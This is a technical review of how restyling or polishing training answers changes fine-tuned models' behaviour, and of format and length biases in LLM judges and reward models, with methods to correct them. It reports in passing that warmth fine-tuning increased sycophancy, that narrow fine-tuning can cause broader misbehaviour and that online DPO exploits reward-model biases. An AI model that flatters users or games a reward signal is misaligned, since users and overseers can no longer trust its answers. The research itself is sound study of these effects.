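Reading the polished answers is a poor substitute for a control run. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to predict how 64 training sets would change a model's behaviour. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, and a leading language model was right in 86%. The team had searched for training sets with unexpected effects, so ordinary polished answers may be easier to judge, but the result still gives little reason to rely on inspection alone.

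The control run should use the same prompts as the run it is compared with. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which studies how narrow fine-tuning can make a model misbehave more broadly, pairs nearly every harmful training set with a harmless one that shares its prompts, subject and format. The only control with different prompts scored 0.275 on the paper's overall measure of changed behaviour, while no other control scored above 0.090. A single case can't prove that the prompts were responsible, but a developer who polishes answers already has two answers to every prompt, so using the same prompts takes no extra work.

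Answers to the same prompts may differ in content as well as style. *PersonaFactory* (2026) fine-tuned models on conversations with identical user messages and differently styled replies. When a model wrote new first replies for 1,000 existing conversations, 42.4% had the same content as the original replies if the model was given no style instruction, and 25.4% if it was given one. The replies written without a style instruction still reflected the habits of the model that wrote them. Models trained on these replies picked up those habits and used headings in about three quarters of their answers.

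### Four versions of the same answers

Han started with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model whose Korean answers were long and heavily formatted. On 637 test prompts, 97.3% of its answers had bullet points, 85.1% had headings, and the median length was at least 1,329 characters. Han wanted short, plain, conversational prose and used a rule-based program as the rewriter. After training on the program's output, 0.6% of the new model's answers had bullet points, none had headings, and the median length fell to 152 characters.

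Most polishing does the opposite, adding headings and lists. Han's results are direct evidence that the form of training answers can affect other behaviour, but they don't show what happens when a rewriter adds formatting.

Every training run used the same 519 prompts and settings. Each version of the answers had three runs (seeds), which differed only in the order of the examples and in random starting values. Qwen3.8-27B wrote the original answers, so the runs on those answers trained the model on its own writing.

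| Training answers | How Han made them | Median length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Qwen3.8-27B's own answers | 1,076 |
| Restyled | Short, plain versions | 143 |
| Truncated | The original, cut at the end of a sentence to match the restyled length | About 143 |
| Short with hedges | New short answers that keep hedges and clarifying questions | 153 |

The restyled answers are less than a seventh as long as the originals, so they must leave out much of the content. "Form" here includes how much content an answer includes. The restyled answers may also differ from the originals by more than the program's edits. Han first trained on 2,992 restyled answers, but they were so close to the model's usual output that the model barely changed. For the 519 answers used later, Han enforced the new style during generation.

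### Answering when the evidence is missing

KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias, includes questions that can't be answered from the accompanying text. For example, a passage might mention an older and a younger person, followed by a question about which of them struggled with a new phone. The correct answer is "unknown", but the untrained model picked a person in 18.59% of 8,139 such questions. The table shows how this rate changed, in percentage points.

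| Training answers | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restyled | +1.34 | +0.46 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Original | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 | −1.53 |
| Truncated | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.87 | −0.49 |
| Short with hedges | −0.64 | +1.71 | −2.52 | −0.48 |

The gap between the runs trained on restyled answers and those trained on the originals is 2.34 points, with a confidence interval of 1.18 to 3.60. The restyled runs named someone without evidence on about 190 more questions. If Han had compared them only with the untrained model, the effect would have looked about a third as large and much less certain. The second and third restyled seeds aren't individually distinguishable from the untrained model. Training on the model's own answers made it abstain more, and without the control runs no one would have known that this offset part of the effect of restyling.

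The interval accounts for the many KoBBQ questions that share a template, but not for variation between training runs, and there were only three runs of each kind. Every restyled run scored higher than every original run, but with so few runs, even that result gives a p-value of 0.10 in a permutation test. The direction of the effect is fairly well supported for this model and benchmark. Its size is much less certain, because one restyled run moved the answer rate almost three times as far as another.

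The test allowed the model only 16 tokens to pick an option, so its answers had no room for layout and could barely vary in length. Training on a different form of answer still changed which option it picked. The change wasn't a general loss of ability, since on KoBBQ questions that the text answers, one model trained on restyled answers scored 89.82%, compared with 88.20% for the untrained model.

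The settings used to run a model can affect its results as much as these training differences do. When Han ran one trained model at a lower numerical precision, its answer rate rose by 3.11 points. A control arm is therefore useful only if the developer evaluates both models with the same software settings.

### Answering more often and answering differently

A model can give more stereotyped answers because it answers more questions, or because more of its answers are stereotyped. Let $A$ be the share of ambiguous questions the model answers and $L$ the share of those answers that are stereotyped. The share of all ambiguous questions that get a stereotyped answer is then $S = A \times L$. With 0 for the untrained model and 1 for the trained one, the change is

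$$S_1 - S_0 = L_0\,(A_1 - A_0) + A_1\,(L_1 - L_0).$$

The first term is the effect of answering more often, and the second is the effect of answering differently. The equation holds for any two models, as multiplying out the brackets shows, so only the sizes of the terms are informative.

For the first restyled seed, the percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Untrained model | First restyled seed |
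|---|---|---|
| Questions answered, of 8,139 | 1,513 | 1,622 |
| Stereotyped answers | 1,304 | 1,405 |
| Stereotyped share of answers | 86.2% | 86.6% |

The trained model gave 109 more answers than the untrained model. At the untrained model's rate of 86.2%, about 94 of them would be stereotyped. The number of stereotyped answers rose by 101, and the remaining 7 come from the trained model's slightly higher stereotyped share. Of the total rise of 1.241 percentage points, 1.154 came from answering more often and 0.087 from the higher share.

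The same pattern appeared in all 17 comparisons between a trained model and the untrained one, some of which involved later training for safety or for financial disclosures. The first term ranged from −13.42 to +1.47 points and the second from 0.00 to +0.45.

The second term isn't enough to conclude that training left the model's preference for stereotypes unchanged, because the two models answered different sets of questions. Suppose a model gives 18 stereotyped answers to 20 questions, or 90%. After training, it gives 19 stereotyped answers to the same 20 questions. It also answers 10 new questions, where the stereotype is weaker, and gives 8 stereotyped answers. The total is now 27 out of 30, which is still 90%. The model has become more biased overall on the original 20 questions, but $L$ hasn't changed.

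The share of stereotyped answers can also rise when a model improves. Han gave a restyled model further training to make it abstain more often. Its stereotyped answers fell from 1,397 to 535, but their share of the answers it gave when it didn't abstain rose from 86.2% to 93.0%, mainly because the training had removed most of the other answers. Only 11 of the 535 were on questions where the model had previously abstained.

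If training on polished answers makes a model answer more questions, its accuracy on the questions it answers can change even if its knowledge doesn't. When an evaluation scores only those questions, reporting the answer rate beside the accuracy shows whether the model is answering more often.

### Why the cause is still unclear

Restyling had made the training answers much shorter, so length could have caused the difference. The truncated answers, which were just as short but otherwise unedited, were meant to test this. Their mean effect was −0.49 points, between those of the restyled and original answers, so neither length nor restyling fully explained the difference.

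Truncation had also changed more than length. The opening of an answer tends to commit to something, while the qualifications and questions come later. Cutting the originals removed most of these:

| Share of training answers with | Original | Truncated |
|---|---|---|
| A clarifying question | 33.7% | 8.7% |
| A request for more information | 25.4% | 7.1% |
| A hedge | 51.5% | 23.5% |
| A Markdown list | 58.0% | 15.2% |

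A developer who cuts answers to fit a length limit could remove hedges without rewording anything, and an edit-rate check on the remaining text would not detect this.

Training on truncated answers didn't teach the model to write short ones. Most of its answers still ran up to the 700-token limit, as they did after training on the full originals. This is probably because each truncated answer was the exact beginning of something the model would have written anyway, so the only unfamiliar part of each example was the single token that ended it early.

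Han then made short answers that kept the hedges and were about as long as the restyled ones. If missing hedges made the model too ready to answer, these runs should have behaved more like the originals. The three seeds came out at −0.64, +1.71 and −2.52 points. Their range of 4.23 points is almost five times that of any other version, so their average is weak evidence either way.

The short answers with hedges also ended on a question more often than the restyled ones (15.2% compared with 3.1%). The model that wrote the short answers had seen up to three sentences of the original answer, which wasn't true of the restyled answers. The short answers were also the hardest of the four versions to learn, judging by the trained model's loss on held-out examples. It would have been better to vary one feature at a time, but if a 150-character answer keeps a clarifying question, the question almost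 has to come at the end.

### Short answers and missing risk warnings

The effect on financial warnings was much larger. Han asked the models about investments and looked for five disclosures based on Korean industry rules, such as warnings that the investor could lose the principal and that deposit insurance doesn't apply. Two programs searched for them, one using strict wording patterns and the other broader ones. The share of required disclosures found was about 22 points lower in the restyled model's answers than in the untrained model's by either program, falling from 27.6% to 6.1% with the strict one and from 36.4% to 14.0% with the broad one.

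Short answers have less room for warnings. Han tested this by asking the restyled and untrained models for answers of about 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. The table shows how many points higher or lower the restyled model scored than the untrained one.

| Requested length | Strict program | Broad program |
|---|---|---|
| None | −21.83 | −22.25 |
| 800 characters | −4.44 | −5.26 |
| 400 characters | −3.29 | −5.10 |
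| 200 characters | −0.33 | +0.66 |
| 100 characters | −0.99 | −1.97 |

When the requested length was the same, most of the gap disappeared. At 100 and 200 characters, the remaining differences could be due to chance. A small gap persisted at the two longer settings, so length doesn't explain the whole gap. The experiment shows that a shorter answer is enough to produce most of the loss, but it doesn't prove that restyling caused the loss in the same way, although that is the simplest explanation.

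Assigning the length of answers in advance is better than correcting for it afterwards. Han first tried a statistical adjustment for the length of each answer, and it reversed the estimated effect. Training had changed the length, so the adjustment removed part of the effect Han was trying to measure.

Developers can get brief answers that keep required content by including that content in the training answers. Han trained another version of the restyled model on 1,076 answers that included the disclosures. When asked for 800 characters, this version wrote a median of 620, compared with 1,062 for the untrained model. Its detected disclosure rate was still more than 70 points higher than the untrained model's.

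These disclosure results have a serious weakness. The software that collected the answers recorded which model it had requested but did not check which one had replied, and Han reused network connections for different models. Han says there is no longer any way to verify which model gave each answer. The KoBBQ runs did check this. Nobody has compared the two search programs with human judgments either, and their agreement depended on the model. The strict program confirmed 67.5% of what the broad one found in the untrained model's answers, but only 43.8% in the restyled model's. Some of the apparent loss could come from the programs missing warnings in unfamiliar wording, but that would hardly explain a fall of 22 points on both.

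### Warm and cold versions of the same conversations

The strongest comparable evidence from other models concerns tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer, then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. The models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Scores on MMLU and school mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model's MMLU score fell, so a developer who checked only these tests would probably have missed the rise in errors.

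As a control, the team trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies, written to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, depending on the model and test condition. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore didn't cause the errors by itself. But no run used the unedited replies, so the study can't show how much of the difference comes from warmth increasing errors and how much from coldness reducing them. For GPT-4o, the warm and cold runs also needed different learning rates.

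Shorter answers probably do not explain the rise in errors. The warm models' answers were somewhat shorter than the original models' (734 against 877 characters), but adjusting for this reduced the rise only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. That adjustment has the same flaw as the one Han rejected. The cold runs are better evidence, because their training answers were concise by design and the models kept their accuracy.

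According to a preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues instructed the rewriter to preserve all factual details, add no bullet points unless the original had them, and keep additions short. They also instructed it to validate the user's feelings. A reply can follow all these rules and still train a model to agree with people. The researchers compared a sample of 50 rewrites with the originals, too few to rule out occasional changes of fact.

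*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes the general claim with prompting experiments. Asking for warmth in every answer lowered GPT-4o mini's score on trivia questions from 73.2% to 62.0%, but asking for empathy only where it suited the request gave the best trivia score. The uniformly warm prompt raised a Llama model's mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6% but made it much worse at medical questions. These results don't overturn those of Ibrahim and colleagues, who found weaker and less consistent effects with prompts than with training. But they suggest that a rewriter that applies one tone to every answer is riskier than one that adapts its tone to the request.

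The details of the rewrite can also matter for safety. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained four models on the same conversations and varied only how a model had rewritten them. Ordinary warm rewriting made two of the four easier to trick into harmful answers. When the rewrite instead made the users' messages less agreeable and the replies warm but de-escalating, safety improved on all four models, and they still became warmer.

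### Rewriting answers in the model's own style

Matched runs also provide some of the best evidence for rewriting. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught three small models new facts from 9,600 question-and-answer pairs in each of two fields. The answers were short, about 30 tokens on average. After standard fine-tuning, the models' scores on five general tests fell by an average of 28.07 points. When each model first rewrote the answers in its own style, scores fell by only 11.52 points. The models learned slightly less from the rewrites, gaining 12.73 points on questions about the new facts instead of 15.23.

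Much of the damage from the unedited answers coincided with a sharp drop in reply length. The median reply on a test of instruction-following fell from 190 words to 20. One model, asked for a letter to a friend in lowercase, wrote a single sentence with a capital letter. Across 60 trained models, those whose answers shrank most also tended to lose the most accuracy. These models learned brevity from short answers, whereas Han's model did not learn it from truncated ones, probably because the short answers were complete and there were far more of them.

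In another comparison, Shi and colleagues mixed general instructions into the training and changed only the source of the answers to them. Scores on the general tests fell by an average of 7.5 points with answers from an existing dataset and 3.1 points with the model's own answers. With the dataset's answers, the model's solutions to mathematics problems stayed the same length, but its accuracy on those problems still fell by 4.3 points.

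*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training the rewriter to match the style of the model that will learn from its answers. The rewritten answers were easier to fit than the original demonstrations and caused less forgetting. The system checked whether each rewrite still did the task and used the original answer if the rewrite failed.

These results fit the earlier finding that models learn better from familiar text. They may also help explain why rewriting was beneficial here but had side effects in Han's study. Shi and colleagues' rewrites moved terse reference answers closer to what the model would have written, while Han's restyling moved the model's own answers further from it. A developer can estimate which way a rewriter moves the answers by comparing the model's perplexity on the original and rewritten versions before training.

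## How automated evaluators score the same content in different layouts

Developers often judge a rewriting method by an evaluator's scores, so they need to know how much layout alone affects those scores. The usual test is to show the evaluator the same answer in plain prose and in Markdown. The pair is shown in both orders because some evaluators favour whichever version comes first. An evaluator that ignored layout would choose each version equally often or call a tie.

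### Markdown against plain prose

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran this test on five models used as judges. The material was 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, following instructions and creative writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an answer to each in Markdown and in prose, with the same content. The bias score is

$$b = P(\text{judge prefers Markdown}) - P(\text{judge prefers prose}).$$

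The preference score runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no overall preference. A judge that chose Markdown 60% of the time and prose 20%, with ties for the rest, would score +0.40.

Soumik measured two other biases on the same scale. In the test for length bias, the judges compared an answer with a longer version that added filler but no new facts. A positive score means they preferred the longer version.

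| Judge | Layout | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

When the judges compared two identical answers to test for position bias, no score exceeded 0.04. Llama's length score is slightly higher than its layout score, although Soumik describes layout as the largest bias for every judge. The common precautions of swapping the order and correcting for length therefore do not address layout, the largest bias for most of these judges. Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, so the scores may not hold for current judges.

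The averages hide large differences between topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude preferred the Markdown version every time in mathematics (+1.00), but in creative writing Gemini's preference was only +0.25 and Claude had no net preference (0.00). GPT-4o looks almost neutral on average because it preferred Markdown for factual questions (+0.40) and prose for creative writing (−0.45). A developer who tested it on a mixture of questions could therefore wrongly conclude that layout didn't affect its judgments. These figures are rough, since each comes from only ten questions.

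The test also assumes that the two versions have the same content. A model wrote both, and models often change a claim's certainty when they reword it. If the Markdown versions were also clearer or more confident, part of their score would reflect that.

### Two human readers

A preference for Markdown could be good judgment if Markdown makes an answer easier to use. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use. They saw the Markdown displayed as headings, bullets and bold type.

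| | Markdown | Prose | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (60 choices) | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 7% |

Four of the five judges chose Markdown far more often than the two people did. Llama chose it in 73% of pairs, but its preference was stronger than that figure suggests, because it called most of the other pairs ties and chose prose only once.

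The human figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, which gives a range of 44% to 70%. Even at 70%, people would choose Markdown much less often than the two Gemini models. But the margin treats the 60 choices as independent, although they came from two people reading the same 30 pairs. One rater chose Markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%. One of them had designed the study, but it is unclear which. The two agreed on 53% of the pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

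These two readers did not share the judges' strong preference, but the sample is too small to establish what readers in general prefer. With an average of six pairs per topic, it provides almost no evidence about particular topics. Soumik suggests that structure may be more useful in technical answers, where most of the judges favoured it most. If so, part of the bias score in mathematics and coding reflects a preference that many readers would share.

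### Removing one feature at a time

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used the paired test before Soumik, in *From Lists to Emojis* (2024). They started with answers that contained a feature such as bold type and removed only that feature, which keeps the wording fixed more reliably than having a model write a second version. They made 200 pairs for each feature and reported the win rate of the formatted answer, counting a tie as half a win. Doubling that win rate and subtracting 1 gives Soumik's bias score, so a win rate of 75% corresponds to +0.50.

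| Evaluator | Bold preferred | List preferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, a general model used as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% |
| Skywork-Critic, a model trained to judge | 99.3% | 88.8% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model that rates several qualities | 98.0% | 50.5% |
| FsfairX, a reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| OffsetBias, a retrained version of FsfairX | 77.5% | 84.0% |

These evaluators date from 2024 or earlier, but they still show that an evaluator's bias can vary between formatting features. ArmoRM showed almost no preference for lists but almost always preferred bold type, so a test of lists alone would have missed its bias. OffsetBias came from an attempt to remove several other biases from FsfairX. Its preference for bold type was weaker than FsfairX's, but its preference for lists was stronger, at 84.0% compared with 68.5%. A developer who corrects one bias therefore needs to test for the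 others again.

### How little biased data a reward model needs

Zhang and colleagues also studied where a reward model's preference for formatting comes from. They took pairs from UltraFeedback, the collection behind TexAes, and deleted all samples with bold type or lists. They then added a small number of pairs whose answers differed only in that the preferred one had this formatting, and trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B.

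With no added pairs, the model preferred bold type 57.5% of the time and lists 51.0% of the time. Adding list pairs equal to 0.14% of the data, or about 100 pairs, raised the preference for lists to 71.5%. The same share of bold pairs raised the preference for bold type only to 61.0%, though it reached 66.0% with a share of 0.35% and 88.0% with 0.7%.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. Of its 71,600 pairs, roughly 500 (0.7%) favoured bold type and 1,000 (1.4%) favoured lists. The reward model scored the bold version higher 89.0% of the time and the list version higher 92.5% of the time, compared with 83.0% and 80.0% for the same mixture in the original experiment. Both reward models learned a strong preference, though its exact strength varied between set-ups.

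A few hundred pairs can have this effect because, as in TexAes, the formatted answer is consistently preferred. The two answers differ in nothing else, so the model can lower its loss on these pairs only by scoring formatting higher. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the remaining data also contained no pairs in which a plain answer was preferred to a formatted one. Ordinary preference data has many such pairs, so it might need more biased pairs to produce the same preference.

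Pairs that mark a polished answer as better than its original closely resemble this design, especially if the rewriter changes little besides layout. A developer who adds a few hundred such pairs to a reward model's training data to create a mild preference for readable answers could instead create one strong enough to outweigh content. This is an inference, since none of these experiments involved training a reward model on polished answers.

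### From the reward model to the assistant

Bias in a reward model matters most when the reward model is used to select another model's training data. Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts. They used each of four reward models to pick the best and worst answers, then trained Llama on these pairs with DPO. Three of the reward models had been trained on added format pairs. Llama already used bold type and lists heavily, and it used both more often after training with any of the four.

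One of those four was the reward model trained on data with no bold type or lists, so deleting formatted samples had not stopped the assistant from drifting towards more formatting. Zhang and colleagues add that filtering removes a substantial part of the data and makes the reward model worse at its main task. They also found that online DPO, in which the reward model keeps scoring the assistant's new answers during training, easily exploits the biases. Adding a heading to an answer is much easier than making the answer more accurate.

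Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, found a similar pattern with unmodified public reward models. When the best- and worst-ranked answers had different amounts of bold type, the best-ranked one had more 65% to 67% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter model was no better than the two small ones. After DPO on these pairs, Gemma 2 9B used 18.6 to 21.2 bold markers per answer, up from 14.8. This experiment is closer to ordinary practice because nobody had planted a bias, but it is weaker evidence about the cause because the answers with more bold type may also have been better in other ways.

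### Three places where bias could enter a rewriting pipeline

A developer who rewrites answers before training may use an automated evaluator to choose the rewriting prompt, select among the rewrites, and score the trained model. The evidence differs for each step.

Suppose a developer tries two prompts, one that keeps every qualification in plain paragraphs and one that adds headings but loses some hedges. A judge that favours Markdown could prefer the second prompt's output, and if the developer then chose that prompt, every answer in the collection would lose some hedges. This follows from the paired tests if the layout preference outweighs the lost content. Those tests kept the content the same, so they don't measure how much lost content the preference can outweigh. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 prefer some answers with worse content and better formatting, but they give these as examples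 and don't report a rate.

If a rewriter produced equally good prose and Markdown versions of each answer and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose between them, 88% of the training answers would be in Markdown, based on its average score of +0.76 and with ties broken at random. With GPT-4o, the share would be 55%. The DPO experiments show that using a reward model to select answers can increase formatting in the trained model, though the answers in those experiments were not rewrites.

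If training changed only the layout of a model's answers, from prose to Markdown, the model would still appear to improve. On questions like Soumik's, its win rate would be 88% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 70% with Llama and 55% with GPT-4o. This doesn't mean that bias produced any particular published gain, such as those on TexAes, where the polished answers may also have had better content.

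| Step | What experiments have shown | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a rewriting prompt | Judges prefer Markdown when the content is the same | A developer would choose a prompt that loses content because its layout scores well |
| Selecting rewrites | DPO on answers that a reward model selected increases bold type and lists | The same happens when the candidates are rewrites |
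| Scoring the trained model | Layout alone can change a judge's verdict | How much of a given model's higher win rate comes from layout |

### Tests where style and quality conflict

Paired tests measure which of two equally good answers an evaluator prefers, but a developer also needs to know whether that preference leads the evaluator to choose worse answers. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, pairs a better answer with a worse one and varies their style. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, and the worse answer does in the Hard split. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on both.

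Two models that Shinoda and colleagues tested scored close to the 50% expected from random choice on Hard comparisons, where style favored the wrong answer. FsfairX chose correctly 88.4% of the time on Easy and 49.8% on Hard. The 70-billion-parameter model got 92.8% and 52.4% right, although it scored 96.6% on RewardBench, a more general test.

A high score on the Hard split doesn't show that an evaluator is unbiased either, because always choosing the plainer answer would get every Hard question right. Shinoda and colleagues describe a correction that estimates the effect of length on each score and subtracts it. The correction mostly reversed FsfairX's bias, raising its Hard score from 49.8% to 80.1% but lowering its Easy score from 88.4% to 59.6%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

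*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar test, Arena-StyleConflict, from real votes. In each of its 1,000 pairs, the answer the voter rejected was at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and had at least as much Markdown. Five reward models agreed with the voters only 32.8% of the time on average. Agreement would be higher in ordinary use, because the test leaves out every case where the voter preferred the longer, more formatted answer. As with the Hard split, an evaluator that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%.

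### Training a reward model to ignore format

Li and colleagues propose a training method called DIR. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, which is zero when the two are unrelated. If $c$ is the reward model's choice between answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$, and $f$ records which answer has the formatting, the aim is to maximise

$$I(c;\, x, y_1, y_2) - \lambda\, I(c;\, f).$$

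The first term rewards the model for using the content of the answers, and the second penalises it for choices that reveal which answer was formatted. The setting $\lambda$ controls the size of the penalty.

Neither quantity is practical to compute exactly. For the first, DIR uses the ordinary reward-model training loss. For the second, it trains a small classifier to predict $f$ from the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two answers. Training alternates throughout between updating the classifier and adjusting the reward model's representations to make the classifier's predictions worse.

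On the data with added format pairs, DIR reduced the preference for bold type from 89.0% to 51.2% and for lists from 92.5% to 52.0%. Accuracy fell from 98.3% to 93.0% in one of RewardBench's four categories but rose by 6.5 to 8.7 points in the other three. Removing the biased examples before training corrected the preferences about as well but lowered accuracy in all four categories by 3.7 to 7.6 points.

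DIR has other drawbacks. The developer must name the bias in advance, label the training pairs for it and retrain the reward model. In a test on length bias, training took 67 minutes instead of 50. A stronger penalty in that test raised the score on RM-Bench's Hard split from 47.9% to 64.4%, but lowered it on the Easy split from 88.9% to 74.9%. When Li and colleagues trained assistants with DIR's reward models, they tested only the correction for length, so the benefit for an assistant's formatting is unknown.

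### Correcting a finished reward model

Shinoda and colleagues' method, CIRM, does not require retraining the reward model. It identifies neurons in the model whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type and words shared with the prompt. When the model scores an answer, CIRM sets each of these neurons to its median activity on a sample of 500 comparisons, so the rest of the model receives the same typical values from them for every answer.

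The method changed less than 2% of the neurons and had little effect on overall RM-Bench accuracy, which went from 68.0% to 68.6% for one reward model and from 71.3% to 71.2% for the other. But it also did little to reduce the share of selected answers with more bold type, which went from 65.3% to 65.0% for the first model and from 67.1% to 68.3% for the second. Assistants trained on the selected answers improved their length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval in all four comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. However, GPT-4 Turbo, which judged that test, preferred bold type 89.5% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so the gains are not clear evidence of better content.

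BiasReducer changes only the last step of a reward model, which multiplies each number in the model's internal representation $h$ by a weight and adds up the results. For each of seven attributes, including formatting, length, confidence and hedging, it finds the direction $C$ in which representations move as the attribute increases. It then changes the weights $w$ to

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C.$$

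Suppose $h$ has just two numbers, one for formatting and one for correctness, with weights of 1 and 2. If the formatting direction doesn't include correctness, so that $C = (1, 0)$, the full edit ($\lambda = 1$) changes the weights to 0 and 2, which is ideal. But if formatted answers also tend to be more correct, the direction might be $C = (1, 0.5)$. The same edit then changes the weights to −0.6 and 1.2, so the model penalises formatting and gives correctness less weight.

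To limit this damage, BiasReducer chooses the edit that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than 2 percentage points. For each new set of answers, it ranks the attributes by how strongly they influence the scores and combines up to four edits. Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's Hard split and from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict. Liu and colleagues used only the Hard split of RM-Bench, and a model can gain on both tests by scoring long or formatted answers lower. The limit on lost accuracy makes a complete reversal of the models' style preferences unlikely, but scores on the Easy split would show how much of the gain came from better judgment.

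They also trained two small assistants by reinforcement learning, using either an original or an edited reward model. Qwen3-4B's average answer grew from 274 words to 331 with the original and 285 with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of its answers 4.29 out of 10 with the original and 4.53 with the edited one. Llama 3.2 3B's answers were shorter with the edited reward model, and their quality was nearly the same (4.02 with the original and 4.01 with the edited one). These results support the correction for length, but they don't include a count of headings, lists or bold type.

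| Method | Requires | Effect on bias | Effect on ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIR | Retraining with a label for each bias | Preference for bold type and lists close to 50% | Down 5.3 points in one RewardBench category, up 6.5 to 8.7 in three |
| CIRM | Access to the model's neurons | Preference for bold type almost unchanged | Within 0.6 points on RM-Bench |
| BiasReducer | Access to the final weights and a sample of answers | Up 8.3 points on RM-Bench's Hard split | A permitted loss of up to 2 points |

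DIR has the best evidence for removing a known preference for formatting, but BiasReducer is more practical for a developer who already has a reward model. BiasReducer's attributes also suit rewriting especially well, because a rewriter that adds bullets may also delete hedges, and an evaluator that also favors confident wording would reward both changes.

### Prompting a judge differently

None of these methods works on a commercial judge whose internals the developer can't see. Soumik tested several changes to the prompt or procedure instead. Requiring the judge to reason step by step before its verdict lowered the layout score from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. It also raised Claude's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 65.2% and left Gemini's almost unchanged. Swapping the order of the answers changed the layout score by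 no more than 0.06.

Better agreement with people doesn't guarantee less format bias. When Soumik combined step-by-step reasoning, a scoring guide and order swapping, Claude's agreement rose further, to 69.5%, but its layout score also rose, from +0.68 to +0.73. A developer choosing a judge by agreement with human votes would have picked this version.

Soumik recommends converting all answers to one format before judging, or telling the judge to disregard formatting, but did not test either approach. Converting polished answers and their originals to plain text would remove most of the layout from the comparison. It would also remove any benefit the layout gives readers, so the developer would have to measure readability separately.

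## Rewriting twice to isolate what a reward model responds to

A test that compares two layouts can mislead if the rewriter changed anything else. If a rewriter adds headings to an answer and also corrects its spelling, either change could explain a higher score from the reward model. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy that doesn't need perfect rewrites. The rewriter changes the feature and then changes it back, and the researcher compares the two rewritten versions with each other, not with the original.

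### The average treatment effect

Statisticians call the quantity of interest an average treatment effect. Let $W$ be 1 if an answer has a certain feature, such as headings, and 0 if it doesn't. For a prompt $X$, let $Y(1)$ be the answer with the feature and $Y(0)$ the same answer without it, identical in every other way. If $R$ is the reward model's score, the average treatment effect is

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big].$$

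This is how much the score would rise on average if every answer gained the feature and nothing else changed. We can't compute it directly, because a dataset contains only one of the two versions of each answer.

A developer may want the average effect over only the answers they plan to change. If they plan to add headings, those are the answers that lack them now. The effect among these answers can differ a lot from the effect among answers that already have headings, which a developer would need when planning to remove them. This could happen, for instance, if the answers without headings are mostly short replies that gain little from headings.

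### One rewrite and two

The simplest estimate of a feature's effect is the average score of answers that have it minus the average score of those that don't. This goes wrong when the two groups differ in other ways. If negative film reviews contain more typos than positive ones, the difference in their average scores reflects typos as well as sentiment.

Rewriting removes this problem because it lets researchers compare each answer with a changed version of itself. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change one feature of each answer and nothing else, but it nearly always corrected typos too, whichever feature it was changing. The difference in reward score between the original and the rewrite therefore includes the effect of those corrections.

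RATE, which stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, adds a second rewrite. Write $\text{Re}(y, 1)$ for the rewriter's version of answer $y$ with the feature and $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ for its version without. If $y$ starts without the feature, the single-rewrite estimate is

$$R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(y),$$

and the RATE estimate is

$$R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),\,0)\big).$$

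If $y$ starts with the feature, the rewriter removes it and then restores it. RATE again subtracts the score of the version without the feature from the score of the version with it. The overall estimate is the average of these differences across all answers.

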